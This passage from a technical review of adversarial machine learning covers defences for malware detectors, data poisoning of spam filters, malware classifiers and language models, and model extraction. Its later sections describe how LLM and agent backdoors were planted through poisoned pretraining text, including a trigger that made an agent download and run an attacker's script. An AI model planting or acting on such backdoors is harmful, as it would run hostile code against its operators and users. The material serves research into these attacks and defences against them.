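| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that included evasive versions of new malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Including evasive versions in the updates preserved nearly all of the accuracy and resistance. However, McFadden and colleagues fixed the attack policy before the test period began, so the attack did not adapt to the updates. An attacker who retrained it after each update would probably succeed more often.

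### Voting over altered or partial copies

Smoothing bases a verdict on many versions of a file, so that a small edit has limited influence. Unlike adversarial training, it can provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no edit up to a certain size will change the verdict on a particular file.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of smoothing. In randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of the file and deletes or blanks out random bytes in each. The detector classifies every copy, and the majority decides. In de-randomised smoothing, the software cuts the file into chunks, the detector classifies each one, and the software counts the votes.

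The certificate for random deletion follows from a short calculation. Suppose the software deletes each byte with probability *q*, and an attacker replaces *r* bytes of the file. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced bytes is *q*^*r*. Such a copy is the same as it would have been before the attack, so its vote can't change. Only the remaining copies can change sides, and they make up a share of 1 − *q*^*r*. If a share *p* of copies originally voted "malicious", the verdict is safe as long as

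*p* − (1 − *q*^*r*) > 1/2

With *q* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.9, this holds for up to 50 replaced bytes. With 51, the attacker might be able to change the majority. The software can't examine every possible copy, so it estimates *p* from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Splitting a file into chunks makes the argument simpler and the guarantee certain. Suppose a file has 12 chunks, nine classified as malicious and three as harmless. An attacker who overwrites bytes in two chunks can change at most two votes, leaving a malicious majority of at least seven to five. Overwriting bytes in three chunks could tie the vote, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

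A certificate shows that a verdict is stable, but not that it is correct, so a malicious file that the detector wrongly accepts can also have one. The guarantee covers only the kind and amount of editing assumed in the calculation, and malware authors can often add far more than 50 bytes. In the chunk example, an attacker could turn a nine-to-three majority for "malicious" into a ten-to-nine majority for "harmless" by appending seven chunks of content from harmless programs. Because the detector adds up votes, harmless content can outweigh malicious content, as in a linear detector.

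### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotone detector prevents this kind of outweighing. In the linear example, the developer would allow no negative weights, so the file's score would stay at 2.5 or rise, however many features the attacker added.

The general condition is

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

where *S* is the set of features in the original file, *o* is the set that the attacker adds, *S* ∪ *o* is the two sets combined, and *f* is the score. The condition puts no limit on the size of *o*. It also holds against an attacker who knows every parameter, because no set of additions produces a lower score. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Malware Detectors by Design*, proved that this property is necessary as well as sufficient for robustness to additions, according to Herzog and colleagues.

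The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a file's score. A genuine messaging app might send texts and read the user's contacts, and so could get the same 2.5 points as spyware. An ordinary linear detector could subtract 3 points for features typical of legitimate messaging apps, bringing the score to −0.5, and let the app through. A monotone detector has to give the app at least 2.5. To avoid the false alarm, the developer has to raise the threshold or reduce the weights of the suspicious features, and either change can let malware through.

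In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotone decision trees to detect Windows malware. Herzog and colleagues report that the detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer's team regarded as the trade-off for security.

### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

The way neural networks combine features causes much of their loss of accuracy on altered files. Each feature of a file contributes to intermediate values that the network uses to calculate its final score. Suppose a suspicious feature contributes 3 to one of these values and each of six harmless features contributes −0.5. If the network adds the contributions, they cancel out to 0 and the evidence is lost. If it takes the largest contribution, the result stays at 3 however many harmless features the attacker adds, because a new feature can change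 the maximum only by exceeding it.

Taking the maximum isn't enough. Suppose the network calculates a value of 3 for suspicious content and 0.5 for harmless content, then subtracts the second from the first to get a score of 2.5. The attacker can't lower the 3, but can add a feature that raises the 0.5 to 4, which brings the score to −1. The final stage must therefore also have no negative weights.

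Herzog and colleagues built an Android detector called MalSets on these principles. It processes each feature of an app separately, takes the maximum across features, and combines the resulting values with non-negative weights. Only this final stage needs non-negative weights, and the earlier layers can use negative ones. An ordinary network that sums its features needs restrictions on its earlier layers too, because they can also lower the score when a feature is added.

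MalSets also avoids a common weakness of detectors that use a fixed list of features, which is that they ignore any permission, web address or component name not on the list. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct feature names in the test period had never occurred in the training year. MalSets uses a general text encoder to convert every name into numbers, so it can still use new names as evidence.

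A monotone detector never lowers an app's score when features are added. If a harmless app contains every recorded feature of a malicious one, the detector must score it at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used a list of 10,000 features, and for 3% when it used all the feature names.

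### How MalSets performed

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained it on apps from 2021, adjusted its settings on apps from the first half of 2022, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they labelled 400 more apps and updated the detector.

Their five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 code fragments to a malicious app. One chose fragments at random without knowing which features the detector used, and another chose randomly from fragments that affected those features. Two tested altered apps on the detector and used its scores to guide their choices. The last had full knowledge of the model and used the method of Pierazzi and colleagues. None evaded MalSets. Evasion through the additions in the test was already mathematically impossible, so it was more informative to measure how much the guarantee would reduce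 accuracy.

Herzog and colleagues compared several types of detector with and without the monotone restriction, using unaltered apps to measure F1.

| Detector | F1 without restriction | F1 with restriction | White-box attack success without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network that sums) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
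| MalSets design (takes the maximum) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

With the restriction, the attack success rate was zero for every detector. MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1, a smaller proportion than the other detectors did, and still did slightly better than an ordinary DeepDrebin. But it did worse than the best existing detector in the comparison, which scored 43.6.

These scores are low in absolute terms. A detector would have an F1 of 38.4 if, for example, it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its alarms were correct. The test was hard because it covered 30 months of change, only about 10% of the apps were malicious, and an app counted as malicious if just two antivirus engines flagged it. Even so, a detector that is immune to additions is not necessarily reliable at detecting malware.

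The value of the restriction depends on how much of the malware is altered. On unaltered apps, the unrestricted version of the MalSets design beat the restricted one by almost 10 points. When the white-box attacker altered the malware, the unrestricted version's F1 fell to 2.3 if the monthly updates didn't include the altered apps. If the updates did include them, its F1 was 36.7, or 30.3 against an attacker who also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets, the restricted version, scored 38.4 in all three of these attack tests.

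Its guarantee applies only to additions. Herzog and colleagues excluded attacks that remove or disguise suspicious features, although they acknowledge these are feasible. An attacker who hides a suspicious function call from the software that extracts the features may still lower the score. A monotone detector of phishing pages could fail in the same way if an attacker edited incriminating words, as Liang and colleagues did.

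The design is also harder to apply in full to Windows programs. It relies on features that are either present or absent, so that adding one leaves the others in place. Some common measurements of Windows files don't work this way. For example, if a detector records each byte value's share of a file, an attacker who adds bytes of one value reduces the shares of all the others.

### Thirty Windows detectors compared

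Researchers often test their detectors on different files and against different attacks, so their published results are hard to compare. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on the same set of about 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. One used decision trees with the EMBER features, as Anderson and Roth had done. Five were neural networks that read a file's bytes directly or as an image, and the other 24 were smoothed versions of four of those networks.

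Ponte and colleagues gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them. Accuracy was the F1 score on files from the same collection as the training data. Stability was the average F1 on files dated from January 2019 to April 2022, giving more weight to periods with more files. Robustness was based on how much altered malware the detector still caught as the number of changed bytes increased. Speed was *e*^(−*t*), where *t* was the average time in seconds the detector took to classify a file when run without a graphics processor.

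| Detector | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER features with decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, which reads about 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn with fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv, which reads about 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
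| BBDnn with random deletions | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The EMBER detector and MalConv both scored 0.99 on a conventional test of accuracy, but MalConv did much worse on later files and on altered ones. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features chosen by people who understand Windows programs still work better than those a network learns from raw bytes, at least with this amount of training data.

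A robustness score of 0.80 describes resistance only to the attacks that Ponte and colleagues chose. Those attacks rewrote an old part of the file header, inserted content before the first section, or injected pieces of harmless programs, with at most 500 test queries for each file. Other attacks can do much better. The programs in Košťál and Jureček's study used a wider range of edits and altered over 90% of the files that an EMBER detector had flagged so that it no longer detected them.

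BBDnn may have scored high partly because it reads only 100 KB of a file. Much of the injected content probably fell outside that portion and so had no effect. An attacker who knew this could try to place the content earlier in the file.

Smoothing had mixed results. The versions of BBDnn that voted over chunks came third to sixth overall, partly because chunks are quick to classify. Detectors that used random deletions or blanking generally ranked low, mainly because they had to classify 100 copies of every file. BBDnn with random deletions took about three seconds per file, compared with about 0.14 seconds for the EMBER detector.

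Smoothing also didn't reliably make detectors more robust. All six smoothed versions of BBDnn scored below the original's 0.79, while another network's score rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.19. Ponte and colleagues suggest that pieces of harmless programs may have swayed the majority votes. These scores may overstate the detectors' robustness, because the researchers lacked the computing time to attack the smoothed detectors directly and used only files they had altered to evade other detectors. The poor results don't contradict the certificates, which cover smaller edits than many of those in the test.

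The ranking leaves out adversarial training, partly because it would have taken too long. The fastest published method took 5.7 days to make three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, and Ponte and colleagues had twice as many. Some of the attack software needed to repeat the earlier work was also incomplete or unavailable.

### Defences inside commercial products

Vendors reveal so little about their products' internal design that outsiders can rarely tell which of these defences customers have. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) inferred a typical arrangement from public descriptions. The product first compares a file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If nothing matches, a model examines the file without running it. If the result is uncertain, the product runs the program in an isolated environment called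 a sandbox, and another model assesses its behaviour.

A file that gets past the first model may therefore still be caught, depending on its score. Suppose the product accepts files that score below 0.2, blocks those above 0.8 and sends the rest to the sandbox. An attacker who lowers a file's score from 0.9 to 0.5 still has to get it through the sandbox, but lowering the score to 0.1 avoids the sandbox.

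The vendor could send more files to the sandbox, but each takes several seconds to process there and only a fraction of a second in the earlier model. Ponte, Demetrio and their co-authors built their own three-stage system to study this trade-off. They found that filtering out more files at the early stages saved computing time and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, but made the whole system easier to attack.

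## Corrupting the data a model learns from

An attacker who alters malware to evade a detector has to repeat the work for each new file. Data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, can instead build the error into the model. Security products are vulnerable to this because their developers keep retraining them on new files and messages, many of them from strangers.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims of attackers who corrupt training data. They may want to make a model useless by lowering its overall accuracy, cause one chosen error, such as accepting a particular malicious file, or plant a backdoor, so that the model misjudges any item containing a chosen trigger. A model's owner will probably notice a general loss of accuracy, but a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the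 trigger appears. Attackers can also tamper with the notes an agent stores for later use or hide harmful code in a model file, but neither attack requires changing the training data.

### Teaching a spam filter the wrong words

Suppose a naive Bayes spam filter, like the one Lowd and Meek tested, is trained on mail in which "invoice" appears in 100 of 10,000 spam messages (1%) and in 10% of legitimate ones. The word's weight is log(0.01/0.10), or about −2.3, so it makes a message look more legitimate.

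An attacker now sends 2,000 more spam messages that contain "invoice", and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. The word then appears in 2,100 of 12,000 spam messages, or 17.5%. After retraining, its weight is about +0.6, which makes genuine invoices more likely to end up in the spam folder.

Nelson and colleagues used this method in 2008 against SpamBayes, an open-source filter. Spam containing a whole dictionary of words made the filter block so much ordinary mail that it became useless. Spam containing the words of one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, made the filter block that message. The attacker needed no control over the labels, which were correct throughout.

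### A baseline that moves with the attacker

Some network detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. Suppose a server normally sends 100 gigabytes a week, and each week the detector resets its alarm threshold to 1.2 times the previous week's traffic. An attacker copying data out of the network increases the traffic by 10% a week.

| Week | Traffic (GB) | Alarm threshold, reset weekly | Alarm threshold, fixed baseline |
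|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 120 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 120 |
| 8 | 214 | 234 | 120 |

The weekly alarm never goes off, although traffic has more than doubled by week 8 (1.1⁸ is about 2.14). A jump from 100 to 214 gigabytes in a single week would have triggered it. Because the attacker increases traffic gradually, each week's theft becomes part of the data that sets the next week's threshold.

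A fixed baseline prevents this. Someone checks that an earlier week contained no attack, and the detector keeps comparing new traffic with that week's 100 gigabytes. The alarm then goes off in week 2, when traffic reaches 121 gigabytes. An attacker can still take up to 20 gigabytes a week unnoticed, but can't raise that limit.

The fixed alarm creates extra work when traffic changes for innocent reasons. Legitimate growth of 3% a week would set it off in week 7, and someone would have to investigate before approving a new baseline.

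Another approach is to use statistics that a few bad values can't change much. Rubinstein and colleagues used these robust statistics to protect network detectors based on principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which many traffic measurements vary together. According to Severi and colleagues, the aim was to limit the effect of small amounts of poisoned data.

If the alarm goes off when traffic exceeds 1.2 times the median of the previous nine weeks, an attacker can avoid it only by keeping growth to about 3.7% a week, which means taking 20 weeks to double the traffic. Under the weekly reset, an attacker adding 20% a week could double it in four. Using the median slows a patient attacker, but only the vetted baseline permanently limits how far they can raise the traffic.

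### A backdoor in a malware detector

Antivirus vendors train detectors on tens or hundreds of millions of files, many of them from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal. Anyone can submit a file to these platforms, and a pool of antivirus engines labels it. Severi and colleagues worked out how an attacker could use this process to plant a backdoor in a detector.

The attacker edits harmless programs so that they share an unusual combination of feature values, called the trigger, and submits them. The engines correctly label the programs harmless, and a vendor adds them to its training data. A detector trained on this data learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file. It passes the vendor's tests because the test files don't contain the trigger, and the vendor ships it to customers. The attacker then adds the trigger to new malware so that the detector will treat it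 as harmless.

Severi and colleagues tried this on the tree-based EMBER detector that Anderson and Roth built. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's score, to choose a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, the detector caught on average less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, all of which had been detectable before the attack. With 1,500 poisoned files, it caught less than half. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

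In those tests the attacker could set the eight numbers freely, but in real files Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their editing tool could change reliably. With 1% poison and a trigger made from these features, the detector still caught 56% to 83% of the malware carrying the trigger, depending on how they chose its values. The edits also failed on some files, and only 61% to 66% of the successfully edited malware still worked. They estimate that an attacker could use about 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malware.

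If an attack's success depends on the share of files that are poisoned, a real attack would also need many more of them. One per cent of a commercial training set could be from 100,000 to several million files. Severi and colleagues varied the share within data sets of fixed size, so their results don't show whether a smaller share would work in a larger set.

### Hiding a single file

A narrower attack aims to hide one malicious file while the detector still catches the rest of its family. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used three extra file sections as the trigger, adding them to the target and to the harmless files most similar to it. An attacker can add these sections to real files because they don't affect what a program does.

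This attack needed far more poisoned data. To stop the EMBER detector from catching the chosen file at all, Shapira and colleagues had to poison 8.7% of the training data on average, or about 52,000 of 600,000 files. Doing the same to a neural network took 7.5%. The EMBER detector's overall accuracy fell only from 97.85% to 97.12%. With 8% of the data poisoned, the attack also hid several real copies of the WannaCry ransomware.

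Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a real vendor would require a few million files. They suggest that a powerful attacker, such as a state, could slip the trigger into a popular code library, so other people's programs would carry it onto the platforms.

### From a web page to a training set

Developers pretrain an LLM on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They then adjust it in post-training with smaller sets of more carefully chosen examples. An outsider who wants to poison the model will usually find the pretraining data easier to reach.

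Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first circulated in 2023, that attackers could feasibly poison data sets collected from the web. Some of these data sets are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the content again. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of images and captions, in this way. Another attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its text. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot may enter the data even if an editor soon removes it from the site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports Carlini's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of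 Wikipedia's text.

Planting text on a web page doesn't guarantee that it will reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for a comment posted by an automated program. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they substituted their own text for existing comments, it survived 71.9% of the time as software extracted the text from the page. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those pages:

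0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this achievable with automated posting. However, they ran the test on stored copies of pages, and real sites may block automated posts.

Small LLMs were also trained on data that included text favouring one company over its rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After post-training on clean examples, the gap narrowed, with rates of 54.0% and 51.3%.

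### What 250 documents can do

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes harder to do in practice as data sets grow. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to corrupt a model.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever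 the trigger appeared.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token given the text before it. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

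The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

Producing gibberish on cue is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues tested it without post-training the models, which might have removed it. They also planted a more harmful backdoor in an existing model, which then complied with dangerous requests that contained the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But they put those examples in the fine-tuning data used in post-training, which is harder for an outsider to reach than the open web. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned web data to a finished assistant, and leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

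### Planting a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training. They tested a backdoor meant to trigger a complex behaviour in the finished agent, which was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some computers. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

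| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (five runs) | 0.6 to 4 billion | Either | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare characters | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare characters | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | Rare characters | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

Using 250 documents, the number that reliably produced gibberish, had no effect here. The most effective backdoor needed about 2,000 times as many, which still made up only 0.1% of the training text. Even then, the agent issued the command in about half of individual attempts. The results in the first three rows come from single runs, so the small difference between 1.4% and 0.8% probably means little.

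Clean post-training did not remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. By contrast, the brand preference that Graf and colleagues found faded. The attack was more successful in larger models, but the largest model Hu and colleagues tested was far smaller than current commercial ones.

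The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. Others, such as a technical note, stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time using the conversations and 92.7% using the statements. The statements are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical prose.

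*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the amount of clean data, and not only the number of poisoned documents, can also affect whether poisoning works. Fine-tuning taught models to answer "Michael" in German while leaving control prompts unaffected. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate stayed between 42% and 62% with up to 400,000 clean examples added. With only 500 poisoned examples, a large amount of clean data weakened the effect.

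For an attacker who wants to make an LLM generally worse, the share of poisoned text does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law:

Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the share of the training text that is poisoned, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, spreading the same poison through ten times as much text would cut the damage to a tenth. Clean text does not weaken a backdoor in the same way, because it hardly ever contains the trigger.

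### Checking where data came from

Content hashes are an easy defence against some of these attacks. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of a list of web addresses includes a hash of each item, users can reject anything that has changed since the list was compiled. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content. It doesn't help if the item was poisoned before the publisher hashed it, as with the files in Severi's attack. Users also lose items that have changed for innocent reasons.

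Provenance records show where each item came from and who has handled it. A developer can use them to give less weight to anonymous sources and, after an attack, to remove everything from a bad source and retrain. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the rest of a page, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Either step should make their attack harder because it depends on such pages, but they did not test this. Provenance records are less useful when an attacker submits files through many accounts or when the poison spreads through a trusted code library.

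In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended both measures in *AI Data Security*. They also advised organisations to use digital signatures, which show who approved a version of the data. These are established practices for protecting software, and they make it harder to alter data unnoticed after an organisation has accepted it. But they can't reveal whether a harmless program from a legitimate source contains a trigger.

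### Filtering the data and testing the new model

Filtering looks for poison in the data itself. Severi and colleagues tested several filters on attacks limited to the 17 features that they could edit in real files. The best was an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest. These are its results for the EMBER detector, with 6,000 poisoned files in the training data:

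| How the attacker chose the trigger's values | Triggered malware caught before filtering | Poisoned files removed | Triggered malware caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 59% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Values that point to neither class | 56% | 6,000 | 99% |
| Values found together in real harmless files | 83% | 204 | 84% |

The filter stopped the stronger attacks completely but also discarded about 11,000 harmless files. It missed nearly all the poisoned files in the attack that blended in best, which was also the weakest. In this test, an attacker could not make an attack both strong and hard to detect. However, the filter relied on the defender's favourable guess that the trigger would use the most important features, and the defender examined only 32 of them. With all the features, the same algorithm found about 1% of the poisoned files.

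Filtering is harder still if a small, fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker can succeed by planting 25,000.

A vendor can also test each retrained detector before releasing it. Shapira and colleagues kept 20 files from each of 234 malware families and compared how well the old and new detectors caught them. If detection of any family fell by more than 20 percentage points, they treated the training data as poisoned. The test exposed about 99% of attacks that tried to hide an entire family by poisoning 1% of the data, with few false alarms. Like the fixed traffic baseline, it relies on a reference that the attacker can't change.

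It caught almost none of the attacks that hid a single file, because the rest of the family looked normal. Lowering the limit to 5 points exposed at least 73% of these attacks but produced false alarms at least 70% of the time. The most promising alternative flagged files on which the neural network's output was unusually uncertain. It caught 44% of the hidden files but also flagged 15% of harmless ones, which is far too many for everyday use.

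Restricting an agent's permissions can also limit the damage from a backdoor that gets through all of these checks. Hu and colleagues recommend these limits, along with human approval of risky commands. Their backdoor works only if the agent downloads and runs a script, so a rule that blocks scripts from unapproved servers would stop the attack even if nobody had discovered the trigger.

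## What an attacker learns by querying a model

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data may still be able to query the finished model, and every answer reveals a little about how it works. With enough answers, the attacker can rebuild the model or train a working copy, which is called model extraction. The answers can also reveal what was in the training data, including people's records and passwords.

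### Solving for the weights

Suppose a linear detector has two features and returns its exact score, including a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The attacker first submits an item with neither feature. It scores 0.5, which is the constant *b*. An item with only the first feature scores 3.0, so *w*₁ is 2.5. An item with only the second scores 0, so *w*₂ is −0.5. With *d* features, *d* + 1 queries reveal every weight and the constant. A linear detector with 2,351 features, as many as EMBER has, would take 2,352 queries.

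The attacker doesn't need such tidy queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that *d* + 1 random ones will almost always give equations with a single solution. The method also works for logistic regression, because the attacker can convert the confidence *p* back into the total *t*:

*t* = log( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services and then extracted them. Extracting two logistic regression models from Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted about two and a half minutes. The models on the other service, BigML, were decision trees, which can't be extracted by solving equations as logistic regression models can. Instead, the researchers used the confidence value returned with each prediction to identify the path an input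 had taken through the tree, and searched for inputs that took new paths. This took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for the other. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

### Verdicts without scores

A system that returns only "malicious" or "harmless" reveals much less per query, but an attacker can still locate the boundary between the two verdicts, as in the good-word attack on spam filters. If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker takes one accepted item and one flagged item, tests the point halfway between them, and repeats the test on the half in which the verdict changes. Twenty tests narrow the boundary's position to about a millionth of the original distance. With enough points on the boundary, the attacker can calculate a linear detector's weights except for their overall scale, which evasion doesn't require. The scale remains unknown because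 doubling every weight, the constant and the threshold changes no verdict. Without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy the more complex models they tested, and their copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Neural networks are harder to extract because their equations are not linear. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that a perfect copy of a network with only 20 hidden neurons, the calculating units between input and output, takes an average of 54,100 queries. It also notes that developers may retune their models daily, so a perfect copy may not be worth the effort.

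Cryptographers study how to recover a network's weights through queries because the task resembles recovering a cipher's secret key by feeding it chosen inputs. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero until its total input rises above zero, and then its output grows in proportion to that input. The boundary between two classifications therefore consists of flat pieces, with bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough bends caused by the same neuron can calculate its weights and work through the network layer by layer.

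*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented the first method for extracting a network using only its output labels without the number of queries or the computing time growing exponentially with network size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this always holds, because a neuron that is almost always on rarely causes a bend in the network's output, and finding such a bend becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

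In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on trained image classifiers using only the labels the classifiers returned. The copies gave the same answer as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. However, the networks had only four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the attacker knew their layout. The attacker could also submit any list of numbers as input, whereas someone attacking a malware detector usually has to submit a real file.

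### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not scale to commercial LLMs, which are far larger, contain other kinds of components, and take words as input instead of adjustable numbers. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) shows how to extract the last layer.

A language model's final layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which is much larger than *h*. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* patterns. If an attacker collects more than *h* lists, the extra ones are combinations of the earlier ones, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the independent lists. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the layer's weights, apart from some transformations that can't be determined from the scores.

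The services showed scores for only a few top tokens, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised different tokens into the top few until they could reconstruct the full list of scores. For less than $20, they extracted the last layer of each of two small OpenAI models and found that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They found *h* for gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

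### How researchers copied a spam filter

Šrndić and Laskov evaded PDFRATE with an imitation trained on public data. An attacker can also train a copy on a detector's own answers, as Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, demonstrated with code for attacking a commercial email filter. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records the steps:

1. The researchers noticed that Proofpoint Email Protection left its model's scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide.
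2. They sent many emails through the system and collected the scores.
3. They picked out one score, which ran from about 1 to 999 and was higher for safer messages, and trained a neural network to predict it from a message's words.
4. They searched this copy for influential words. "Calculation" and "asset" were among the good ones, while "software" and "unsub" were bad.
5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that scored well on the real system.

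According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the scores reached outsiders through bounce messages. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could send back a notice that included the headers containing the scores. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the problem as a vulnerability, alongside ordinary software flaws.

Proofpoint rated the severity as low. It replied that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also had a newer engine that adapted to each recipient. If so, a good score did not guarantee delivery. Proofpoint still advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before it could cause a bounce, and said they could also remove the headers.

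Removing the scores would not have entirely prevented copying. In another MITRE ATLAS case, researchers scanned a collection of files with a Kaspersky antivirus product and trained a copy using its predictions as labels. They then altered malware to evade the copy, and most of the altered files also evaded the real detector.

Developers can't rely on secrecy to protect a detector that answers unlimited queries. Designers of a good cipher make sure its outputs reveal nothing useful about the key, and users can change a key that leaks. But a detector's outputs have to depend on its parameters in a useful way, and a retrained version will probably have many of the same weaknesses. Developers should therefore test the detector against an attacker who has a copy of it.

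### Copying commercial language models

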